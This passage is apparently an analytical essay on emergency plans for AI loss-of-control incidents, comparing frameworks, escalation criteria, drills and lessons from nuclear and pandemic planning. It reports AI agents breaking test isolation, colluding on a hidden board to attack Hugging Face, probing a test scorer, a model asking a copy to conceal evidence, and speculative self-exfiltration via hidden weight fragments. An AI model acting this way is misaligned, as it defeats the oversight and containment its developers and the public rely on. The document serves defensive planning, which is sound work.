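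| Gruetzemacher | Classes 0, 1 and 2 | Developers stop small incidents; political leaders authorise large shutdowns | Leaves out detection, verification and international coordination |

Stix and colleagues sort incidents by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. A Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and its economic damage is below the threshold at which American agencies count an event as national. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control covers permanent disasters such as human extinction.

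These levels help a government decide which risks to spend money on. They would help a duty officer less, because nobody would be left to respond to the Strict level, and the line between the other two depends on economic damage that nobody can know in the first hour.

The Playbook's advice on prevention is more useful during an emergency. It recommends that developers review each system's "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and give the system only the permissions it needs for its task. A developer that has done this already has a list of everything to revoke if the system misbehaves.

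Gruetzemacher's classes depend on what responders would have to do. In Class 0, they disrupt at most one data centre. In Class 1, they restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down a cloud region or part of a network. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, on a large scale and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

He suggests that each class of containment is warranted when the incident's damage exceeds the damage the containment would do. The comparison is sensible, but it should use the damage still to come. Suppose that shutting down a cloud region would cost $2 billion and would prevent half of the $20 billion of damage an escaped model might do. By the cost-loss rule, the government should act if it thinks the chance of that damage is above 20%, even if the model hasn't harmed anyone yet.

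To estimate that chance, responders need to know what the model has been doing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators. One is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow instructions. Another is manipulation, which includes working with other AI systems to get around human control. Both can appear before a model has done any damage.

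### Accident or adversary

Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, AI systems may interact too fast for people to supervise them, as trading programs do in a stock-market crash. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately undermines human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. For adversarial cases, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until investigators confirm that the threat is gone.

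The distinction between an accident and an adversarial incident matters most when somebody wants to switch the system back on. In the first hour, responders may be unable to tell which they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to do so. A developer should let the circuit-breaker act in both cases, then treat the incident as adversarial until it has evidence of an accident. This loses some working time if the incident was an accident, but a developer that wrongly assumes an accident may release the model again.

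Speed is most valuable in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, when a capable model has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable computers. Suppose a cloud company finds 200 copies of an unreleased model running on rented machines. Watching them for a day might reveal other copies, but if the copies double every six hours, there will be 3,200 by then. It would usually be better to cut off the 200 immediately, keep an isolated copy for study and search for any others afterwards.

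The developer should also stop every copy of the same model in its own offices, including those helping with research, and revoke any passwords and payment accounts the model could have used. Investigators need phones and a chat system that the model has never had access to. They shouldn't rely on another copy to search the logs, because in testing GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

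Containment alone doesn't end the emergency. An adversarial AI might hide its weights in pieces on thousands of home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the authorities relax. This scenario is speculative and would require a model unusually skilled at planning and hacking, but it shows why inactivity is weak evidence that a model is gone. Gruetzemacher proposes that data centres restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, much as a personal computer can.

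For the largest incidents, shutting down electricity or computer networks could do more harm than the AI has done so far. People depend on electricity for medical equipment, and food supplies depend on computer networks. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare for the consequences of a shutdown, beginning with food. Leaders would also be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that hospitals and shops could manage for a week.

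### When to involve other countries

An escaped model may be running on computers in several countries, so a plan needs a rule for telling their governments. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for sorting incidents into three groups: "escalate" for incidents that need international coordination, "alert" for those that call for shared information or support, and "discard" for those that need no international response.

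Officials apply the criteria in order, first asking whether AI was a cause and whether other rules exclude the incident, as those rules might exclude a military operation. They then check for three events that require escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. For other incidents, they look for related cases, rate the harm and ask whether it is spreading across borders or is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

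The rule about acting before harm comes from public health, where a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI needs the same rule when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Theft of model weights fits well, because the developer can see that the weights are gone but not what the thief does with them.

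Existing laws mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53 treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. The law drops the harm requirement in only one case, when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. The EU's AI Act also generally requires harm before a company must report.

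These laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. In one test case, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, all of people who had not consented. Each image alone would rate as a moderate harm, and officials would rate the harm as severe only if they grouped the images. European financial rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause.

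Some harms are ongoing, so an alarm triggered by any occurrence would never stop. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance and escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. The same approach could help with what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", a gradual loss of control in which institutions come to depend on AI until they can no longer manage without it.

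The team tried its criteria on ten cases, of which five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. This is a useful check that the sequence works, but the same people designed the criteria and chose the cases, and ten cases cannot show how often the criteria would raise false alarms. The case that the team classed under loss of control, in which an autonomous agent pursued a strategy its developers hadn't intended, came out only as an alert. Before using the criteria, governments would have to define exactly when a developer has lost control.

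They would also need somewhere to send the warning. Chatham House suggests giving existing organisations ready-made protocols they can use without waiting for states to negotiate. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. That is quicker than writing a treaty, but it works only for emergencies within some organisation's remit.

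### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Fortune.

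| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI detects nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The victim notifies the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | Detection and containment |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | Learning |

The delay was in detection. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had made it public. It began containment the day it identified them, and the training pause and investigations followed over the next five weeks.

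A faster reporting deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI didn't notice the attack until a week after it ended. SB 53 allows 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice allows five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

Two other rules could have helped. The first would require an automatic circuit-breaker that stops a test as soon as an agent contacts an outside computer, which might have ended the attack on 11 July. The second would require every developer that runs hacking tests to check its own logs within a day of a publicly reported attack on another technology company. OpenAI might then have identified its agents by 17 July, three days sooner, but this would not have prevented any of the harm, so the circuit-breaker is much more valuable. It would also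 need to monitor traffic among agents, because a monitor that examines each agent separately can miss a shared message board.

Anthropic's delay was longer, at least three months from the earliest tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured security tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A plan could have required someone who hadn't set up the test to confirm beforehand that it couldn't reach real targets, and to review the logs within a week of its end. The first check might have prevented the break-ins, and the second would have cut the delay from months to days.

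OpenAI responded faster in September than it had in July. It stopped the run in which an agent had questioned an outside chatbot, and it published an account within five days. One case is not much evidence of a lasting improvement.

The plans differ in how they would classify the Hugging Face attack. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a Deviation. Gruetzemacher would put it at Class 0 at most, since OpenAI could stop the agents without shutting down anyone else's infrastructure. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, it would need international escalation if it counted as a loss of developer control. The last classification seems best, because 700 agents worked together on an attack without their developer's knowledge, and the damage was small partly by luck.

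The attack is also hard to classify as either an accident or the work of an adversary. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. They were apparently not trying to escape human control, but they coordinated and pursued a goal, and would probably have worked around a simple obstacle. Responders should judge such a system by what it is doing, because finding out why may take weeks.

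### Four other emergencies

Hastings-Woodhouse says a centralised American AGI project should prepare for five crises: a pause forced by catastrophic risk, a threat of war, AGI in China, theft of model weights and an internal coup. She wants plans as detailed as the one the United States kept for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003, although the first steps she proposes are brief. The table combines the two foreign threats and adds suggested decisions and who would be responsible for them.

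| Emergency | First decision | Owner | Hardest trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Whether to assume the thief has a working copy | Developer's head of security | Warning possible victims or keeping the thief unaware |
| A rival near AGI, or threatening force | Whether the evidence is good enough to act on | President, advised by analysts outside the project | Falling behind or taking risks in a race that may not exist |
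| A halt because of unacceptable risk | What to tell rivals | Board for the halt; president for disclosure abroad | Giving convincing evidence or keeping a dangerous method secret |
| A power grab from inside | Whom to trust with the evidence | An inspector outside the project's chain of command | A shutdown power strong enough to work, or one too weak to abuse |

**Stolen weights.** The head of security should assume that the thief has a working copy, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The thief may also have altered the original, so the developer should compare it with an offline copy before using it again. Withdrawing the model from customers would achieve little, since the thief can run it without the developer's service.

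The most useful response to a theft is to prepare the people the thief might attack. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and get the flaws fixed first. This is hard to do secretly. Intelligence officers may want to keep quiet for a while to learn who has the weights, but a public warning lets every hospital and bank protect itself. The general counsel could warn the operators of critical services on the first day and agree with the government to tell everyone else on a set date, no more than a week or two away.

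The government takes over the response if the thief is a foreign state. Cloud companies can look for a criminal who rents enough computers to run a frontier model, but a state may have data centres of its own. The president then has to negotiate with that state or reduce what it can do with the weights. Either way, officials should expect the American lead over that country to have largely disappeared, and shouldn't rely on any plan that depends on it.

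**A rival's breakthrough.** Reports that a rival is close to AGI are likely to be wrong even when the sources are good. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that China is within six months of AGI, and a source then reports that it is. If such a source would report this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the chance rises only to 31%. The president should order a second, independent check before telling the project to hurry.

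Hastings-Woodhouse gives two warnings from history. The Manhattan Project's leaders accepted a small risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, partly because they misjudged their rivals' progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply, although later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from earlier trends. She recommends tracking how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in and where the leading researchers work. These signs change slowly and are hard to fake all at once.

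If the second check confirms the report, the US government could race, but it could also propose that both countries stop and let each other verify that they have, or concentrate on defending its computer networks. The best choice depends on whether the Chinese system appears to be under control. An uncontrolled AGI would endanger both countries, and the United States might then do better to offer help than to speed up.

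A rival may instead threaten force because it believes the American project is about to succeed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government should be ready for a nuclear-armed state to threaten strikes, although that state would probably try espionage and cyberattacks first. The president has to decide within hours whether to pause the training run that prompted the threat. Refusing could lead to war, but giving in might encourage more threats. A short pause while the two governments talk would delay the project only slightly. The president can present the pause as a routine safety check if the project has paused for such checks before, which is another reason to make them routine.

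A project may stop training because its board finds the danger credible and sees no safe way to continue for some time. In that case, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends telling China about the halt, giving it verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability and starting work on a non-proliferation treaty.

The evidence has to convince China, a rival that would gain from continuing. A bare announcement could look like a trick to make China stop, but full details might show it how to build a similar model. The project could let foreign experts watch the model misbehave in a secure facility without telling them how it was trained. Britain's AI Security Institute could examine the model first, since China might trust a second country's findings a little more than America's alone.

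A company that halts by itself faces a similar problem with its competitors. They may train the same kind of model within months, so they need to know what went wrong. The company should tell them which tests revealed the danger before it explains how it trained the model. It also has to guard the halted model closely, because an abandoned model is easy to neglect and would be especially attractive to a thief who didn't share the board's concerns.

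A few people within a project might try to use its AI to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that stopping them might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The first sign could be a small group using a lot of computing power without explanation, or someone switching off the logs of what the models are doing.

An employee who notices this can't safely report it to the project's leaders, who may be involved. The plan needs an inspector outside their chain of command, with a copy of the logs that nobody inside the project can delete. The inspector should be able to suspend everyone's access, including the director's, to the most capable models at once, so that nobody has to work out in the first hour who is involved.

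Such a power could help someone seize control, for instance by locking out the lawful leaders at a critical moment. It would be safer to let the inspector stop the models but not run them, and to require both the board and a congressional committee to agree before anyone restarts them. Military intervention carries a bigger risk of the same kind, because the officers who took over the data centre would have the models. If soldiers have to secure the site, their orders should be to cut the power and guard the doors, and none of them should have the passwords.

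## What makes a plan usable in a crisis

A detailed plan is useless if the people on duty don't know it exists or find that it doesn't fit the emergency. Government plans have failed for each of these reasons. Comparing them with plans that have worked at least once suggests eight features to look for: a trigger that someone can read, a named owner with legal authority, resources already in place, brevity, familiarity to those who must act, rehearsal, a revision date and a rule for ending the emergency.

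### Two pandemic plans that governments set aside

When COVID-19 arrived, Britain's only national pandemic strategy was one the Department of Health had published in 2011. Hallett (2024), the retired judge who chairs the country's COVID-19 inquiry, found in its *Module 1 report* that the government "virtually abandoned" the strategy when it first faced the disease.

The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which means 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. It also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it dealt mostly with how to cope with the sick and the dead. It did not consider lockdowns, and Britain had no system for mass testing or contact tracing. Ministers had to invent all of these during the emergency.

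In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. One of its 22 lessons was that people relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu instead of consulting the plans. In June 2020, three months after the first lockdown began, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The board responsible for them did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

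Britain might not have done better if it had followed its strategy. Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, called it "woefully inadequate", and Hallett largely agrees, though she blames him and his predecessors for not examining it sooner. South Korea and Taiwan did better early on, using laboratories and tracing systems they had built up after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Their staff also had recent practice, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of their success came from the equipment.

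The American case is closer to a good plan that went unused. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014–16, National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook for emerging diseases and listed novel coronaviruses among the threats. It set out questions for officials to work through, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment and, if not, whether to release the national stockpile. Politico's *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook* (2020) reported that the new administration heard about the playbook in 2017 but never adopted it as policy. An official replied that it was dated and that later biodefence plans had replaced it.

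After the administration changed, no one was responsible for the playbook. Its length doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since it set out what each department should ask and when. Nobody can say how many lives it would have saved, because departments could have asked whether there were enough masks and still been short of them.

### A plan without legal authority

Lee Clarke's examples of "fantasy documents" also include the evacuation plan for Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part. The electricity company then wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic. In 1985 a state court ruled that the company had no legal power to do so, and the plant never entered commercial service.

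An AI developer would be in a similar position if its plan relied on cloud companies shutting down their customers' machines at its request. The developer could fix this by signing contracts in advance or by naming a government agency with the power to order the shutdown. If no agency has that power, the developer should note this in the plan, because the first action would then be to ask for a law granting it.

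### Emergency classes at nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Staff took almost three hours to declare a site emergency. American regulators later required every nuclear plant to use the same four classes of emergency, each with actions attached.

| Class | Situation | Main action added at this class |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined | Notify state and local authorities |
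| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Staff the plant's emergency centres |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or are likely to | Staff the centre outside the plant and prepare to warn the public |
| General emergency | The core is damaged or soon will be, and radiation could escape | Recommend that people evacuate or take shelter |

A nuclear plant's emergency thresholds are conditions that operators can read from instruments, such as a radiation level or the loss of all outside power for 15 minutes. Once the instruments show such a condition, the plant has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify the authorities. The shift manager can declare it without asking an executive. The plant rehearses its emergency plan with state and local governments every two years.

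Plants have used the lower classes in real emergencies. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 1990, a truck hit a power-line support and one reactor lost all its main power for 36 minutes. Staff declared a site area emergency within about 20 minutes and lowered the class after restoring power. But the failure also disabled the main network for warning local authorities, which delayed the notification. No American plant has declared a general emergency, the most important class, since 1979, so that class remains untested.

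The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant shows why the owner matters as much as the trigger. At 4:45 p.m. on 11 March, the operator reported that it could no longer confirm it was cooling two reactors. Only the prime minister could legally declare a nuclear emergency, and he did not do so until 7:03 p.m. The emergency centre, about five kilometres from the plant, had no radiation filters, so its staff had to abandon it within days.

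AI developers can copy the nuclear system only where they have an indicator that is equally easy to read. Software can record that an agent in an isolated test has contacted an outside computer, and a duty officer could use that record to declare an emergency within 15 minutes. No instrument shows that a model has become dangerously capable. Evaluators need weeks to determine that, so a plan needs slower triggers for it.

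### The 1% rule and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres across, in December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network had already agreed to issue a notification whenever an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The estimated chance for 2024 YR4 passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the network issued its notification two days later. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

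It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then collapse. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earth diameters long, with the Earth on it and every position equally likely. The chance of impact is 1%. Better observations might shorten the line to 32 diameters while still including the Earth, which raises the chance to about 3%. If one more observation then shows that the Earth is not on the line, the chance falls almost to zero.

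If such estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 objects that just reach the threshold will miss. The network can tolerate this because a notification mostly leads astronomers to point more telescopes at the object. Actions that take more resources have stricter thresholds. Governments should start preparing on the ground only if the chance is above 10%, the object is larger than 20 metres and the impact is less than 20 years away.

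Because of the rule, astronomers did not have to argue in January about whether a 1% chance warranted a public announcement. This was an easy test, though, because the possible impact was almost eight years away, the experts agreed on the physics, and nobody had to spend much money. An AI evaluator can also tie an inexpensive action to a low probability, but it will rarely see a false alarm resolved in four weeks.

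### Crisis checklists

The only randomised evidence comes from medicine. In the surgical trial by Arriaga and colleagues, checklists cut the share of missed critical steps by about three quarters. According to *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, a summary by the American health agency AHRQ, every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants would want the checklists used if they were the patient.

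Checklists also improved performance in other simulations. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one in which intensive-care teams completed nine key actions with checklists and seven without. In another, on a surgical ward, checklists cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. Researchers have mostly relied on simulation because real emergencies are rare and unpredictable.

However, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* tested checklists with primary-care staff in their own workplaces and found no significant benefit. In 76% of cases, staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly, and a reminder to inject adrenaline doesn't help much if the person can't work the injector. The researchers also suggest that the volunteers tested in simulated settings in the earlier trials may not represent ordinary staff at work.

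The two results fit together if checklists help people remember steps they already know how to carry out. A developer should therefore give its duty officer a one-page list and have the officer practise every step on it, such as revoking a model's passwords. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* notes that emergency skills fade, so the officer has to keep practising.

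### How strong the evidence is

| Criterion | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Readable trigger | Nuclear classes; 2024 YR4 | Moderate, but both use physical measurements |
| Owner with legal authority | Fukushima; Shoreham | Moderate: clear failures, no controlled comparison |
| Resources in place | Britain compared with South Korea and Taiwan; Vogtle; Fukushima | Fairly strong: several cases agree |
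| Brevity | Surgical checklists | Weak: the trial compared a list with memory, not with a longer plan |
| Familiarity | Exercise Cygnus; the 2016 playbook | Moderate |
| Rehearsal | Skills that fade; the primary-care trial | Moderate for skills, weak for political decisions |
| Date for revision | Britain's 2011 strategy | Mostly judgement |
| Rule for ending | Vogtle | Mostly judgement |

The strongest evidence is for having trained people use a written list. Nobody has run a trial of expiry dates or of rules for ending an emergency, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

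A rule for ending emergency powers also needs to be hard to evade. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, yet presidents have kept the one over Iran in force since 1979. An AI plan should make renewal depend on evidence from someone other than the official who holds the powers.

### What exercises on AI crises have found

RAND's "Day After" games are the largest published series. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

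Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the scenario closest to a loss of control in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran it as a game four times with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled and that were spreading through computers worldwide.

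The players could not agree on a response without knowing who was responsible. They wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if the AI had acted alone, and they thought doing both would be very difficult. They therefore looked for actions that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

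They also discovered how much they lacked:

- a quick way to trace an AI agent to its owner
- a way to shut down particular machines instead of all of them
- communications that the AI could not have compromised
- backups for food, finance and health care
- a private channel to China for this kind of emergency

They had no written plan for using any of these. In the two games where they discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines. Their concern about tracing the attack looks realistic, given that OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents in July 2026.

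*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games in which 119 players faced a pandemic from an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In a game about AGI itself, Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move faster than normal government procedures allow. A plan should therefore include a fast procedure that is already lawful, because officials may otherwise improvise one.

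Intelligence Rising is a longer game about competition between the United States, China and their AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Players who ran companies tended to stress safety to governments and neglect it internally. Governments reacted late. Teams routinely stole model weights or algorithms, and deception was common even when they agreed to slow down. Good outcomes almost always needed cooperation, which usually happened only when governments imposed it.

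### What a game can prove

These findings depend heavily on the games' designers. Smith and colleagues' players asked for better ways to identify an attacker, but their scenario had hidden the attacker's identity. Intelligence Rising sets its players up as rivals developing powerful AI, so it is unsurprising that they race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then told the players that this had raised the odds of China invading Taiwan, which may be reasonable but was the moderator's own judgment.

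The data are also thin. For Intelligence Rising, they are the three lead facilitators' recollections, collected by an independent expert through structured questioning. For the Robot Insurgency games, RAND's analysts picked out the issues that seemed decisive from notes, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. No player's decisions could end a real career, start a real war or ruin a real company. The games can't show how often real governments would cooperate, or whether isolating a data centre would stop an AI.

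A game is good at exposing gaps in a plan. If a dozen experienced officials can't name the person who could order a cloud company to switch off its machines, one game is enough to show that the plan has no owner for that action. Smith and colleagues intend to let future players criticise prepared playbooks, which should reveal more gaps.

RAND could also copy the surgical trial by giving half its groups a playbook and comparing the results. Its 52 runs had two turns each, for a total of 104 decision points. That is about as many as the trial's 106 emergencies, although two turns in one game are not independent. The researchers would have to agree beforehand on which steps count as correct, which should be possible for routine steps such as warning hospitals or calling the right agency.

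### Timing how long a halt takes

A drill can measure how long an emergency response takes, which is hard to learn from discussion alone. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a proposal written for Britain's 2023 AI summit, calls for regulators to rehearse an emergency with AI developers and computing companies and record how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a model from users. Miotti wants an international AGI body to run the system, but a single developer and an outside evaluator could already hold the same drill.

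The four most useful times to record in a shutdown drill would be when the alarm sounds, when someone with authority gives the order, when the last chip stops, and when an outsider confirms the shutdown. If the chips stop within two minutes of an order that took five hours to obtain, the developer needs to change who can give the order, and faster software would be a waste of money. Withdrawing a model needs a separate drill, because copies may be running at several cloud companies.

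A few successful drills are weak evidence that a plan is reliable. If a developer holds n independent drills and all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. That limit is 53% after four drills and 14% after 20. Quarterly drills would take five years to reach 20, so monthly drills are better, with some held at night and some when the usual duty officer is away.

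A drill should set a training run back only modestly. Developers regularly save the run's state, so a halt loses only the work since the last save and the time needed to restart. A developer worried about damaging its largest run could start with small ones, as long as it eventually includes the largest. The drills should also be unannounced, because staff who know the date will wait by the phone, and their response times won't show how quickly they would act on an ordinary Sunday night.

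### Publishing the plan or keeping it secret

Secrecy weakened Britain's preparations. Only eight of 42 local emergency forums took part in Exercise Cygnus. The Local Government Association did not obtain the report on the exercise until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. It did not hear of an earlier coronavirus exercise until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing quarantine might be needed would have changed local planning.

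Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*, she also gave the British governments six months to reply to her own recommendations, and gave a public update in January 2025 after receiving their responses.

AI plans contain more information that an adversary could use. A thief would benefit from knowing which alarms a developer relies on, and someone who could imitate an official's order might shut down a rival's training run. A model trained on public text could also learn how its developer intends to contain it. But if a plan is kept entirely secret, a cloud company can't prepare for its role, and Congress can't ask why an official ignored a trigger.

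A developer can publish the triggers, the owners' job titles and legal powers, and the conditions for ending each action. It can share phone numbers, authentication codes, detection methods and unfixed weaknesses only with those who need them, including an outside evaluator. It should also publish drill results, or at least the times and pass rates. The Alaskan oil-spill plans that Clarke criticised reassured people because outsiders saw the promised response times but not the actual ones.

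Requiring a company to publish its drill failures has a drawback even when the information wouldn't help an adversary, because the company may choose easy drills. The evaluator should therefore choose the date and the scenario.

### How quickly a plan goes stale

Hallett wants Britain to reassess its emergency strategy at least every three years. That would be far too slow for AI, because time horizons will grow 512-fold in three years if they keep doubling every four months. Even three months' growth could take them past a badly placed trigger.

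Some parts of a plan go out of date faster than others. The principle that any technician may stop a run could last for decades, while a list of phone numbers can be wrong within a week. Suppose a plan names ten people and each has a 20% chance of changing jobs in a year. The chance that all ten are still in their jobs is 57% after three months and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) after a year. A plan should therefore name posts as well as people, give each owner a deputy, and have someone call every number once a month.

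| Part of the plan | When to review it |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Monthly |
| Indicators and trigger values | Every three months, and before each new frontier model enters internal use |
| Prepared responses | After every drill, serious incident or milestone |
| Legal powers | When a relevant law or court ruling changes, and at least yearly |

Patrick Vallance, the British government's former chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that critical documents should carry an expiry date, and Hallett agrees. The idea is sensible, but if the updated plan is late, the duty officer might have no valid plan. The old version should therefore stay in force after its expiry date, and its owner should have to tell the board and the outside evaluator why the update is late.

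Frequent revision gives a developer more chances to weaken its promises and makes the plan harder to learn. If the duty officer's list changes every month, practice on the old one may even do harm. The developer should keep the steps on the one-page list as stable as possible and put the figures that change in a separate table.

### How the AI plans score

The table scores five kinds of AI plan. "Yes" means the feature is working now, "partly" means it works with serious gaps, and "on paper" means the authors propose it but nobody has put it into practice. The scores are judgements about published plans, and developers may have better private ones.

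| Criterion | Developers' safety frameworks | Clymer's plan | *AI 2040* and MIRI's agreement | Loss-of-control plans | Safeguards for a centralised project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable trigger | Partly | On paper | No | On paper | On paper |
| Owner with legal authority | Yes, for its own models | On paper | On paper | On paper | On paper |
| Resources in place | Partly | No | No | No | No |
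| Brevity | No | On paper | No | No | On paper |
| Familiarity | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Rehearsal | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Date for revision | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Rule for ending | Partly | No | On paper | On paper | On paper |

Safety frameworks score highest because companies use them whenever they release a frontier model. Their triggers are rated only "partly" because evaluators often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer usually relies on its own confidence in its safeguards when deciding to end a pause. The frameworks also cover only some emergencies, so a high score doesn't mean a company is ready for a theft or a government order.

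*AI 2040* and MIRI's agreement lack a trigger because both begin when political leaders agree to act. That is reasonable for a treaty, but it gives officials nothing to watch for. The loss-of-control plans have useful severity levels, but if an AI escaped, a duty officer would have to turn several long documents into a list of steps. The proposed safeguards for a centralised project are more concise, since the rule that lets technical staff halt a run fits in a sentence.

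Some of the missing features need new laws or years of construction, but rehearsal needs neither. A developer already has the staff and the legal power to halt one of its own training runs without warning and time how long the halt takes.
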